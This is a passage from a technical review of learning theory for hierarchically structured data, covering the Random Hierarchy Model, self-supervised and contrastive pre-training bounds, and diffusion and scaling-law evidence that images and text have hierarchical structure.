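A learner who collects these frequencies can sort the nine pairs correctly without any labels. Frequencies collected in the other direction, from the first pair to the second, do not separate a from c, because b and c are equally likely to follow either of them.

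The theorem of Korchinski and colleagues therefore assumes that the grammar is separated, so that the context vectors of any two hidden symbols differ by at least a constant times √(1 − f)/m. Here f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of all possible groups that the grammar allows, and it must be below 1. The theorem also assumes that the grammar is balanced, so that each of the vm allowed groups occurs with a probability of order 1/(vm), and that the clustering method tolerates small errors. The algorithm then recovers every hidden symbol and rule below the root, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

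P ≥ C·[vm + vm³/(1 − f)]·log(Lvm/δ)

examples, for some constant C. The depth L enters only through the logarithm.

As in the supervised case, the exponent of m comes from comparing signal with noise. Given a group's parent, about m rules of the grandparents contain that parent at the right place, and each pairs it with a sibling that has m rules of its own. About m² equally likely routes therefore lead to the predicted symbol. Frequencies from m² random routes differ from the average by about 1/√(m²) = 1/m, so this is the typical separation between context vectors, which is the signal. The noise is the sampling error of each context vector, which is about √(vm/P) because each group occurs about P/(vm) times in the sample. Signal and noise are equal at P = vm³.

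For the grammar with 243 inputs (v = 32, m = 8, s = 3 and L = 5), each of the 256 allowed groups then occurs 64 times, and both the signal and the error are 1/8. The table compares the two objectives at each level, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Hidden level | Predicting visible symbols | Predicting hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 1,048,576 | 16,384 |
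| 4 | 8,388,608 | 16,384 |

The algorithm can use the same 16,384 strings at every level, so about 16,000 examples replace 8.4 million. The theorem does not guarantee success with this many examples, because its proof requires errors eight times smaller than the separation. For δ = 0.01, this requirement and the logarithm together multiply the number of examples by about 750, to 12 million. At five levels, the guarantee is therefore no better than the estimate for predicting visible symbols. It is better only for deeper grammars.

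Simulations support the smaller estimate of how many examples are needed. Korchinski and colleagues ran the algorithm on grammars with L = 5, s = 3 and v = 8, and reconstruction became accurate once P was of order vm³. The number of examples needed grew as m^(3.1 ± 0.3), compared with the m⁶ expected from predicting visible symbols.

### Networks that predict their own representations

The algorithm takes the number of clusters as input and uses an off-the-shelf clustering method. Korchinski and colleagues also built a neural version, a stack of L − 1 modules trained together by gradient descent. Each module contains a predictor, which estimates the symbols in neighbouring groups, and a clusterer, which assigns similar predictions the same code. The codes are the input to the next module. The network had far more codes available than there were hidden symbols, so it could have given every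 synonym its own code and learned no hierarchy. A penalty on assigning similar predictions to different codes prevented this.

With L = 4, s = 3 and v = 10, the number of examples needed grew like m^2.9, whereas it would grow like m⁵ if the model predicted visible symbols. This fit excludes the smallest grammar (m = 7), and including it lowers the exponent to 2.7. In a separate series, the number of examples did not change as the depth grew from three to seven levels. The scaling also held when Korchinski and colleagues blocked gradients between the modules, so that each module learned only from its own predictions.

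Their other test used data2vec, a published method for speech, images and text. It has two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives an input with some positions masked, and the teacher receives the complete input. At each masked position, the student predicts the average activations of the teacher's last few layers. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the targets change during training.

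Data2vec has no explicit hierarchy, but on grammars with L = 4, s = 2 and v = 16 the number of strings needed grew like m^2.8. Korchinski and colleagues measured this by freezing the trained network and fitting a small classifier for the root symbol to its activations. For the same transformer trained to predict masked symbols, the number grew like m⁵. The comparison used one random seed and values of m from 3 to 7, and it shows how the number grows with m, not which method needs fewer examples at a particular size.

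Korchinski and colleagues explain the result by dividing training into phases:

- At the start, the teacher's activations contain little more than the masked symbol itself. Predicting them means predicting visible symbols from nearby groups, which takes about vm³ examples and teaches the student the hidden symbols at level 1.
- When the teacher has absorbed these symbols, its activations contain them too. The student then has to predict a hidden symbol from neighbouring groups of hidden symbols, which again takes about vm³ examples and teaches it level 2.
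- Each later phase raises the prediction by one more level, until the student has learned level L − 1.

The process could fail if student and teacher settled on the same constant output, which would make prediction trivial. In this account, this does not happen because, until the last level, the targets always contain something the student has not yet learned.

This is an argument about data2vec, not a proof. It treats the teacher as fixed within each phase and assumes that gradient descent finds every correlation above the sampling noise. It also assumes that the teacher's activations contain the learned hidden symbols in linear form, and measurements agreed with this. Measurements also agreed with the prediction that synonyms come to have similar activations. Synonyms did so at all three levels below the root once the sample size reached the order of vm³, but never at the root.

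Korchinski and colleagues conclude that explicitly stacking several such predictors, as some researchers have proposed, is probably largely redundant. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover two recent image and video methods that supervise several levels at once and report state-of-the-art results. They also suggest testing the theory directly on language by training data2vec and a next-token model of the same architecture on samples of increasing size. The theory predicts a large gap between the two models for small samples and similar representations for very large ones.

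All these results assume a fixed tree, which is their main simplification. When the tree varies from string to string, a learner also has to find which part of the string each hidden symbol covers. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) predicts how many labelled examples are needed to learn grammars of this kind, and the prediction held for several architectures. The paper leaves the extension to next-token prediction open.

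### Attaching the class labels

A learner cannot recover the classes from unlabelled strings alone. In the small grammar, it can discover that ab, ac, ba, bc, cb and cc are possible and equally common, but not that ab, ac and ba belong to one class. In general there are vm allowed groups at the top, and the learner needs labels to divide them among the v classes.

Korchinski and colleagues give only the order of this number, O(vm). The figures below are the present author's calculation. In the grammar with 243 inputs there are 256 top-level groups, and if they are equally common, each labelled example reveals the class of a random one. When k groups remain unlabelled, the next example shows one of them with probability k/256, so it takes 256/k examples on average to label one more. The total is

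256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/256) ≈ 1,570.

This is the coupon collector's problem, and the usual approximation, 256·ln 256, gives about 1,420 labelled examples. After 590, the learner would already classify about 90 per cent of new strings correctly. Supervised training from scratch needs about a million labels for the same grammar, so 16,000 unlabelled strings can replace almost all of those labels.

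### Captions as a substitute for labels

Captions can fill even this last role. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples for the task. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the standard network ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled pictures that ResNet-50 was trained on.

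Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, explain why this can work. CLIP's training is contrastive. For each picture, the encoders have to pick out its own caption among K captions, the other K − 1 of which belong to other pictures, and they do the same for each caption among K pictures. The probability that a given caption is the right one is proportional to p(caption | picture)/p(caption). The best similarity score is therefore, up to a constant,

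S(picture, caption) = log [p(picture, caption) / (p(picture)·p(caption))].

It is positive if the two occur together more often than by chance.

In classical statistics, a summary of the data is sufficient if it keeps all the information about the quantity of interest. For repeated tosses of a coin, the number of heads is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, and the order of the tosses is irrelevant. Oko and colleagues define how far an encoder E falls short of this as

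Suff(E) = I(picture; caption) − I(E(picture); caption),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. An encoder is ε-sufficient if it loses at most ε of this information. Oko and colleagues prove that the loss is at most the gap between the achieved contrastive loss and the best possible one, multiplied by 1 + C/K for some constant C.

The constant C grows like a power of c, where the ratio inside the logarithm is assumed to lie between 1/c and c. This assumption may be unrealistic. A caption that fits only one picture in a million has a ratio of about a million, so c would have to be at least that large.

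If little information is lost, the error on later tasks is also small, because applying the same processing to two distributions never moves them further apart. For zero-shot classification, Oko and colleagues average the scores of M captions for each class, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted class probabilities is then at most of order Suff + 1/M. A text-to-image diffusion model that receives only E(caption) has an extra squared error per pixel of at most 2B²·Suff, where B is the largest pixel value. For a vision-language model, which writes text about a picture, the divergence summed over the whole text is at most Suff. The last two bounds assume unlimited data and networks of unlimited size for the later task. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* similarly proves that in retrieval, where relevant items should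 rank above irrelevant ones, the ranking approaches the best possible one as the contrastive loss approaches its minimum.

### Two trees with a shared root

These inequalities do not explain why a network of feasible size can compute the score. To explain this, Oko and colleagues assume that a single hidden root variable generates both the picture and the caption, each through its own tree with L levels. They call this the joint generative hierarchical model. As in Mei's model, siblings are independent given their parent, and no transition is extremely rare.

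Given the root, picture and caption are independent, so the probabilities of the root's values contain everything that one reveals about the other. The best score is

S(picture, caption) = log Σ_s P(s | picture)·P(s | caption)/P(s),

with s running over the root's possible values. The four-leaf tree from the discussion of belief propagation gives an example. There the noisy leaves made y = 1 the more likely root, with probability 0.82. If a caption gives y = 1 a probability of 0.9, the sum is (0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1)/0.5 = 1.51, so picture and caption occur together 1.5 times as often as by chance. If the caption gives y = 1 a probability of only 0.1, the sum is 0.49.

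Each encoder therefore only needs to run the upward pass of belief propagation on its own tree. Oko and colleagues construct a transformer with one block per level, in which each position in the sequence corresponds to a leaf. In each block, a feed-forward network updates the message at every position, and an attention layer combines the messages from nodes that share a parent. The similarity formula then merges the two lists of root probabilities. For diffusion and vision-language models, a deeper transformer also runs the downward pass.

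The table gives their bounds for training on n picture–caption pairs, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Every variable has S possible values, and every node has at most m children.

| Task | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | Excess loss | √(S²L¹¹m²/n) |
| Zero-shot classification | Divergence of class probabilities | √(S²L¹¹m²/n) + 1/M |
| Text-to-image diffusion | Squared error per pixel | √((SL⁸m² + W)·S⁵L³/n) + S⁷λ²·(Suff + 1/W) |
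| Vision-language model | Divergence per word | √((SL⁸m² + W)·SL³/n) + √(S⁵λ²·(Suff + 1/W)) |

In the last two rows, n is the number of pairs used to train the generator while the encoder stays fixed. W is the width of a small adapter network between the encoder and the generator, and λ is large when different root values are hard to tell apart. The first term comes from training the generator, and the second from information the encoder lost. The bounds for later tasks also hide factors that can grow exponentially with the number of children per node.

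The number of leaves, d, affects the required sample only through L, which is log d/log m. Oko and colleagues stress that the required sample therefore grows more slowly than d. This comparison is misleading for realistic sizes, because with three children per node L¹¹ is smaller than d only if the tree has at least 36 levels, or more than 10^17 leaves. For a tree with L = 4, S = 10 and m = 3, the first row requires about 4 × 10^11 pairs for an excess loss of 0.1. Like Mei's analysis, the theorems assume that training finds the best network in the class.

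Oko and colleagues ran simulations on this tree, in which picture and caption have 81 leaves each. They trained transformers on 3.8 million pairs, a tiny fraction of the number in the bound. A five-layer transformer did not reach the smallest possible contrastive loss, but its representations gave nearly optimal results in zero-shot classification, diffusion and text generation. An extra loss that pushed the network towards the steps of belief propagation almost closed the remaining gap, which suggests that the network was large enough but training had got stuck. A one-layer transformer did much worse on every task.

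They also tested whether the trained networks behave like belief propagation on unfamiliar data by training them at one noise level of the tree and testing them at others. A network that had learned belief propagation for the training distribution should make the same errors at the new noise levels as belief propagation that still uses the training probabilities. The diffusion and text models came close to this, but the ordinary contrastive encoders deviated more.

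### The dimension of what two views share

In the joint model, the encoder's output needs only S numbers, however large the picture is. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025), in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, prove a related result for continuous data without assuming a tree. They define k* as the number of dimensions in an ideal representation of the shared information. Encoders that minimise the contrastive loss produce representations with an intrinsic dimension of exactly k*, even if the designer gives them a larger output. The result requires training to also adjust the temperature, which sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarity scores.

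In one experiment, the two inputs had 20 coordinates each, two of them shared, and the encoders had three outputs. After training on 12,000 pairs, the representations had an intrinsic dimension of about 2. The theorem covers the ideal loss, with unlimited data and all possible functions, so it doesn't give how many pairs are needed.

It does suggest how much pre-training could reduce the labelled data needed for a later task. By the rate for Lipschitz functions, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 10^22 labelled examples with 20 variables and 10^4 with two, ignoring constants. This reduction applies only if the label depends on the two shared coordinates. If it depends on the other 18, an encoder with exactly two dimensions has discarded the information the task needs.

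### When pre-training does not help

The same problem arises when captions omit information a task needs. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) compares zero-shot prediction with a predictor trained directly on labelled pictures. It splits the gap between the two into three parts. Estimation error comes from having a finite number of pairs and prompts, and prompt bias comes from prompts that do not match the captions and labels in the data. The third part, residual dependence, measures how much the label still depends on the picture once the caption is known.

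Suppose the task is to decide whether a dog wears a collar, 30 per cent of dogs wear one, and the captions contain only the word "dog". The best zero-shot predictor assigns every dog a probability of 0.3, with an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. More picture-caption pairs do not reduce this error, even though the collar is visible in the pictures. Oko and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that picture and label are independent given the caption. Mehta and Harchaoui point out that this analysis in effect sets both prompt bias and residual dependence to zero.

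Pre-training without captions can lose information in a similar way. The method SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it, changing its colours or blurring it, and trains an encoder to match them. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, bound the error on a later task by a constant times

√Suff + ε,

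where ε is the error that the alterations themselves cause on that task. Cropping and blurring rarely change whether a picture shows a dog, so ε is small for that question. For naming the colour of a flower, random colour changes make ε large, and a perfectly sufficient encoder does not remove it.

If an RHM grammar allows every possible group (f = 1), all strings are equally likely and their symbols are independent, so self-supervised learning cannot recover the rules even from unlimited unlabelled strings. Supervised learning still works in principle, because the class correlates with the groups. Korchinski and colleagues discuss a recent experiment in this setting by Ariane Delrocq and colleagues, who used a learning rule derived from a self-supervised method. The network learned the hierarchy because each update also received a signal indicating whether two strings had the same class.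 It needed about m^L examples, as many as ordinary supervised training.

Pre-training is also unnecessary when the later task has enough data of its own. In simulations by Oko and colleagues, training the encoder and generator together from the start brought the error close to the minimum too. This is consistent with their bounds, in which joint training removes the term for information lost by the encoder.

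## Evidence that images and text have such structure

The guarantees for trees matter in practice only if real data resemble the output of a tree. Estimates of intrinsic dimension and local dependence do not settle this, because they concern distances between examples and links between nearby pixels. Researchers cannot observe the hidden variables of a photograph, so they have worked out what a tree would imply for quantities they can measure and checked whether images and text match these predictions.

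### Adding noise to an image and removing it

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Antonio Sclocchi, Alessandro Favero and Matthieu Wyart used a diffusion model to study the structure of images. They added noise to an ImageNet photograph up to a chosen time t, ran the model backwards from there, and compared the resulting clean image with the original. The model generated 256 × 256 images without class labels, and its noising process reached pure noise after T = 1,000 steps.

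With little noise, only details change, such as a leopard's eyes. With more noise, the leopard turns into a wolf or a butterfly, but small parts of the original often survive. The butterfly has the leopard's colours and black spots, and a sofa that replaces a car has armrests shaped like the car's headlights. Earlier observers of such experiments had concluded that only large-scale features survive a lot of noise.

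Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart measured the effect by giving both images to ConvNeXt Base, an image classifier, and comparing its activations layer by layer. Early layers respond to local details and the last layer scores the classes, so the layers stand in for the levels of a hierarchy. The similarity measure is 1 if two sets of activations point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The main plot uses 10,000 images, ten per class, though the number in the introduction is 100,000.

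Similarity dropped sharply at the last layer around t = T/2, while in the early layers it fell smoothly as t increased. The curves therefore crossed, and after the drop the network's responses to the two images were most similar in the early layers. Three ResNets, a different family of classifiers, showed the same pattern.

### What the tree model predicts

For data from the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), belief propagation can do the denoising exactly. In a simplified version of the noise, each leaf assigns probability p to its true symbol and divides the rest equally among the others. The true group of s leaves then has probability p^s. All other groups share the remaining 1 − p^s, but the grammar allows only a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of them, and belief propagation discards the rest. After rescaling, the probability of the true parent symbol is about

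p′ = p^s / (p^s + f·(1 − p^s)).

The full formula has a small extra term for other groups that happen to share the same parent. It applies again at every level up to the class.

With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, f is about 1/4. If p is 0.35 at the leaves, the full formula gives 0.97 ten levels higher. If p is 0.25, it gives 0.03, which is chance level for 32 symbols. The boundary is at p = 0.29, so a small change in noise near it determines whether the class can be recovered. The transition is sharper in deeper trees. The lowest hidden symbols depend mostly on a few nearby leaves, so their probabilities change gradually with noise.

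The transition occurs only if sf is below 1. A small error δ at each leaf becomes an error of about sfδ at the parent, so if sf exceeds 1, errors grow at each level and even slight noise destroys the information about the class in a very deep tree.

The formula agreed closely with belief propagation on simulated trees with ten levels. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart also trained a seven-layer convolutional network to classify strings of 128 symbols from an RHM. Its layers showed the same crossing as ConvNeXt's.

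The agreement with ImageNet is only qualitative. Nobody has measured v, m or s for photographs, so the theory predicts the shape of the curves but not a transition at T/2.

A sudden change of class is also weak evidence by itself, because it occurs without any hierarchy. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart tested data from two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions. The similarity of the class scores dropped at about 0.6T, but the similarity of the hidden layers of a classifier trained on the clusters dropped with it, and the curves did not cross. This excludes the simplest alternative explanation, that clusters alone produce a crossing. But Gaussian clusters have no local details that could survive a change of class, and a model with classes and independent details, but nothing in between, would probably produce a crossing too.

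### Changes that come in blocks

A second experiment tests for the intermediate levels of the hierarchy. When noise erases a hidden symbol, denoising may replace it with a different one, and the leaves below it then tend to change together. High-level symbols almost never change at low noise and almost always change at high noise. Near the transition, they change in some runs but not in others, so large blocks of leaves change or stay the same together.

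Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, measured how many tokens tend to change together. They started many diffusion runs from the same example and recorded which tokens changed in each run. They then added up the correlations between changes at all pairs of positions, including each position with itself, and divided by the sum of the self-correlations. The result, called the susceptibility, is roughly the size of a block of tokens that change together. It is 1 if tokens change independently and 8 if they always change in separate blocks of eight.

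For RHM strings of 512 symbols, with the same v, m and s as above, the susceptibility peaked at a noise level of about 0.74, close to the 0.73 that corresponds to the boundary p = 0.29. The noise level here is the share of each leaf's probability that is spread evenly over all symbols. The table shows the experiments on real data.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Data | WikiText | ImageNet |
| Type of noise | Hidden tokens | Gaussian |
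| Positions compared | 128 tokens | 7 × 7 patches |
| Starting examples | 300 | 344 |
| Runs per example and noise level | 50 | 128 |
| Time of the peak | About 0.6T | 0.6T to 0.7T |
| Reach of the correlations at the peak | 7 to 8 tokens | Across the image |

For text, the time divided by T was the fraction of hidden tokens. For images, an encoder from the CLIP model turned each patch into a list of numbers, and the size of a change was the distance between the patch's lists before and after the change.

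As an alternative, Sclocchi and colleagues tested a Gaussian random field, a random pattern whose correlations decay as a power of distance and which has no hidden variables. In this field, the reach of the correlated changes kept growing until t = T, because noise erases fine waves first and coarse waves last. So long-range correlations in the data do not by themselves produce a peak at intermediate noise.

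This is better evidence than the class transition, but it does not establish that the structure is a tree. Seven or eight tokens is about the length of a phrase, and the susceptibility for text counts only distances up to ten tokens. A 7 × 7 grid leaves little room to show how correlations decay with distance. Sclocchi and colleagues leave it to future work to relate the blocks in text to grammatical structure. A few layers of overlapping hidden variables might produce a similar peak, and some researchers who describe images by wavelets have found a hierarchy across scales whose graph is not a tree. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart suggest that this could result from choosing wavelets as the hidden variables.

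Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), concludes that the experiments support the idea that natural data has compositional structure, which seems right. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) goes further, citing the transition as showing that the structure is "genuinely hierarchical". The Gaussian clusters show why the transition alone is not enough to establish this.

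### Correlations in text and scaling laws

Grammars also imply that the amount of training text limits how much context a language model can learn to use. In an RHM, correlations weaken by a factor of m per level of the tree, so they decay with distance t roughly as t^(−β), where β = log m/log s. With P training examples, sampling noise of order P^(−1/2) hides all correlations beyond a distance of order P^(1/(2β)). Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the same limit holds for language models trained on real text.

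"Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired by deep neural ..." tests the conjecture that a model needs more training text to use correlations between more distant characters. The tests used Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, treated as strings of characters. Correlations decayed as a power of distance, with an exponent β of about 1.4, so using twice as much context should take 2^(2β), or about seven, times as much text. Transformers with different context lengths stopped improving at training sizes that followed this rule, and their learning curves coincided after rescaling. The result supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that text has a tree structure, because the conjecture needs only correlations that decay with distance, which many processes without a tree also produce.

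Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned the idea into a prediction of scaling laws, the power laws by which the loss of a language model falls as its training data grow. They used two measurements. The first is β, now for words and word fragments instead of characters. The second is γ, which describes how uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as the number n of known preceding tokens grows, in proportion to n^(−γ). A training set of P tokens makes about P^(1/(2β)) preceding tokens usable, so the excess loss should fall as

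P^(−γ/(2β)).

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Factor of extra data that halves the excess loss | 42 | 136 |

Cagnetta and colleagues compared the predicted exponents with those fitted to the learning curves of transformers. The two agreed within the uncertainty of the fits for up to 10 of the first 12 data points on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and for all 8 on WikiText.

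The agreement is impressive for a formula without adjustable parameters, but the researchers had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting every context in the text is impossible. The estimates were consistent across architectures. For WikiText, the researchers fitted β only to distances up to about 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations follow a different power law.

The formula assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the tokens within its reach. If so, going from 10 usable tokens to 20 on TinyStories takes 2^1.76, or 3.4, times as much data, even though the number of possible contexts from a 10,000-token vocabulary grows from 10^40 to 10^80. Cagnetta and colleagues checked the assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens, where the remaining errors did fall faster than the overall scaling law. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel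 methods.

The formula does not involve a tree, and other theories explain scaling laws by other means, such as skills that occur with very unequal frequencies or the intrinsic dimension of the data. The experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context, while current models handle 100,000 tokens or more.

### Small deformations and sparse features

A picture of a dog still shows a dog if its ears move slightly apart. In 2021, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues compared more than a dozen neural network architectures trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Those whose outputs changed less under small smooth deformations, relative to how much they changed under random noise, made fewer errors. Both this relative sensitivity and the error fell as the training set grew from 512 to 50,000 images.

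*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) explains this with a sparse version of the RHM. Each symbol a rule produces occupies one of s₀ + 1 consecutive positions, and the other s₀ are blank. Blanks produce only blanks at the next level. Moving a symbol among its s₀ + 1 positions is a discrete counterpart of a small deformation and leaves the class unchanged.

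They trained networks that matched the tree until the test error fell to 10 per cent. Convolutional networks needed a number of examples proportional to

(s₀ + 1)²·n_c·m^L.

Networks with separate weights at every position needed about s^(L/2)·(s₀ + 1)^L·n_c·m^L training examples. With L = 3, s = s₀ = 2 and n_c = m = 10, the input has 216 positions, of which only 8 contain symbols. Ignoring constants, convolutional networks need 90,000 examples and networks with separate weights need 760,000. The factor (s₀ + 1)^L arises because a weight used at only one position receives a blank in most examples. Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation for why the factor is (s₀ + 1)² for convolutional networks.

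In these experiments, networks became accurate at about the same training set size at which they became insensitive to deformations and to exchanged synonyms. Shifted versions of a hidden symbol, like synonyms, have the same correlation with the class, so the network can group them in the same way.

For real images, only the predicted link between deformations and accuracy has support so far. Tomasini and Wyart could not test the predicted link between synonym exchange and accuracy because, they point out, nobody has a procedure for exchanging the synonyms in a photograph. They built the model to explain a known pattern, and a network could also learn to ignore small shifts in data without a hierarchy.

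### How realistic the grammars are

The RHM has a fixed tree, unambiguous rules and equal rule frequencies, and real language has none of these. "I saw the man with the telescope" can be parsed into two trees, and a few words make up a large part of any text. The RHM's rules are also context-free, so the ways a symbol can expand don't depend on the symbols around it. Cagnetta and Wyart note that such rules cover most, but not all, natural-language syntax.

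They defend the assumptions of equal frequencies and unambiguous rules because these make it possible to calculate the effects of a hierarchy. They attribute the steps in the model's correlations to these simplifications and the fixed tree, and expect the approach to apply more widely if other models keep the overall power-law decay. The 2026 work on scaling laws likewise aims at a "coarse-grained scaling description" that deliberately ignores details such as a peak in the correlations at a distance of about ten tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues compare this to phase transitions in physics, where very different materials share the same exponents.

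The RHM can't be a literal model of text, because no RHM with a realistic vocabulary reproduces both measured exponents. In an RHM, γ is log(1/f)/log s, so v^(s−1) = s^(β+γ). For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, β is 3 and γ is 2, which gives a scaling exponent of 1/3. With WikiText's values, the same relation gives a vocabulary of 2.3 symbols for s = 2 and an even smaller one for larger s. The mechanism, in which more data reveal longer correlations, may still carry over to text.

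*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* drops the assumption of equal frequencies. At one level of the tree, the k-th rule of each symbol has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), similar to the distribution of word frequencies. The network can detect a rule of probability q only after about v·m^(L−1)/q examples. With equal frequencies, q = 1/m and this is the usual v·m^L. With unequal ones, the network learns common rules early and rare rules late, and the classification error falls as

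s^(L−1)·(P/(v·m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a)).

For v = m = 100, L = s = 2 and a = 1, reaching a 10 per cent error takes about four million examples, ignoring constants. If all the rules were equally frequent, about a million would be enough to learn the whole grammar. The hierarchy still determines when the error starts to fall, but the rate of decline after that depends on the rare rules.

For predicting the next token, unequal rule frequencies change the final loss but not the scaling exponent. Experiments with transformers trained on four-level grammars confirmed this, even when each symbol at the lowest level had only a single rule. The exponent depends on how correlations weaken from level to level, which the frequencies at one level do not affect. This gives some support to the claim that scaling exponents stay the same when the details change, though the experiments changed only one level of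 the tree.

The work on parsing grammars of uniform depth drops the assumption of a fixed tree for classification but not for next-token prediction. Context-dependent rules may matter more, because a tree cannot represent them. *Learning curves theory* suggests that including these rules and varying trees could help explain why transformers and convolutional networks perform differently, and how language models learn from examples in their prompts.
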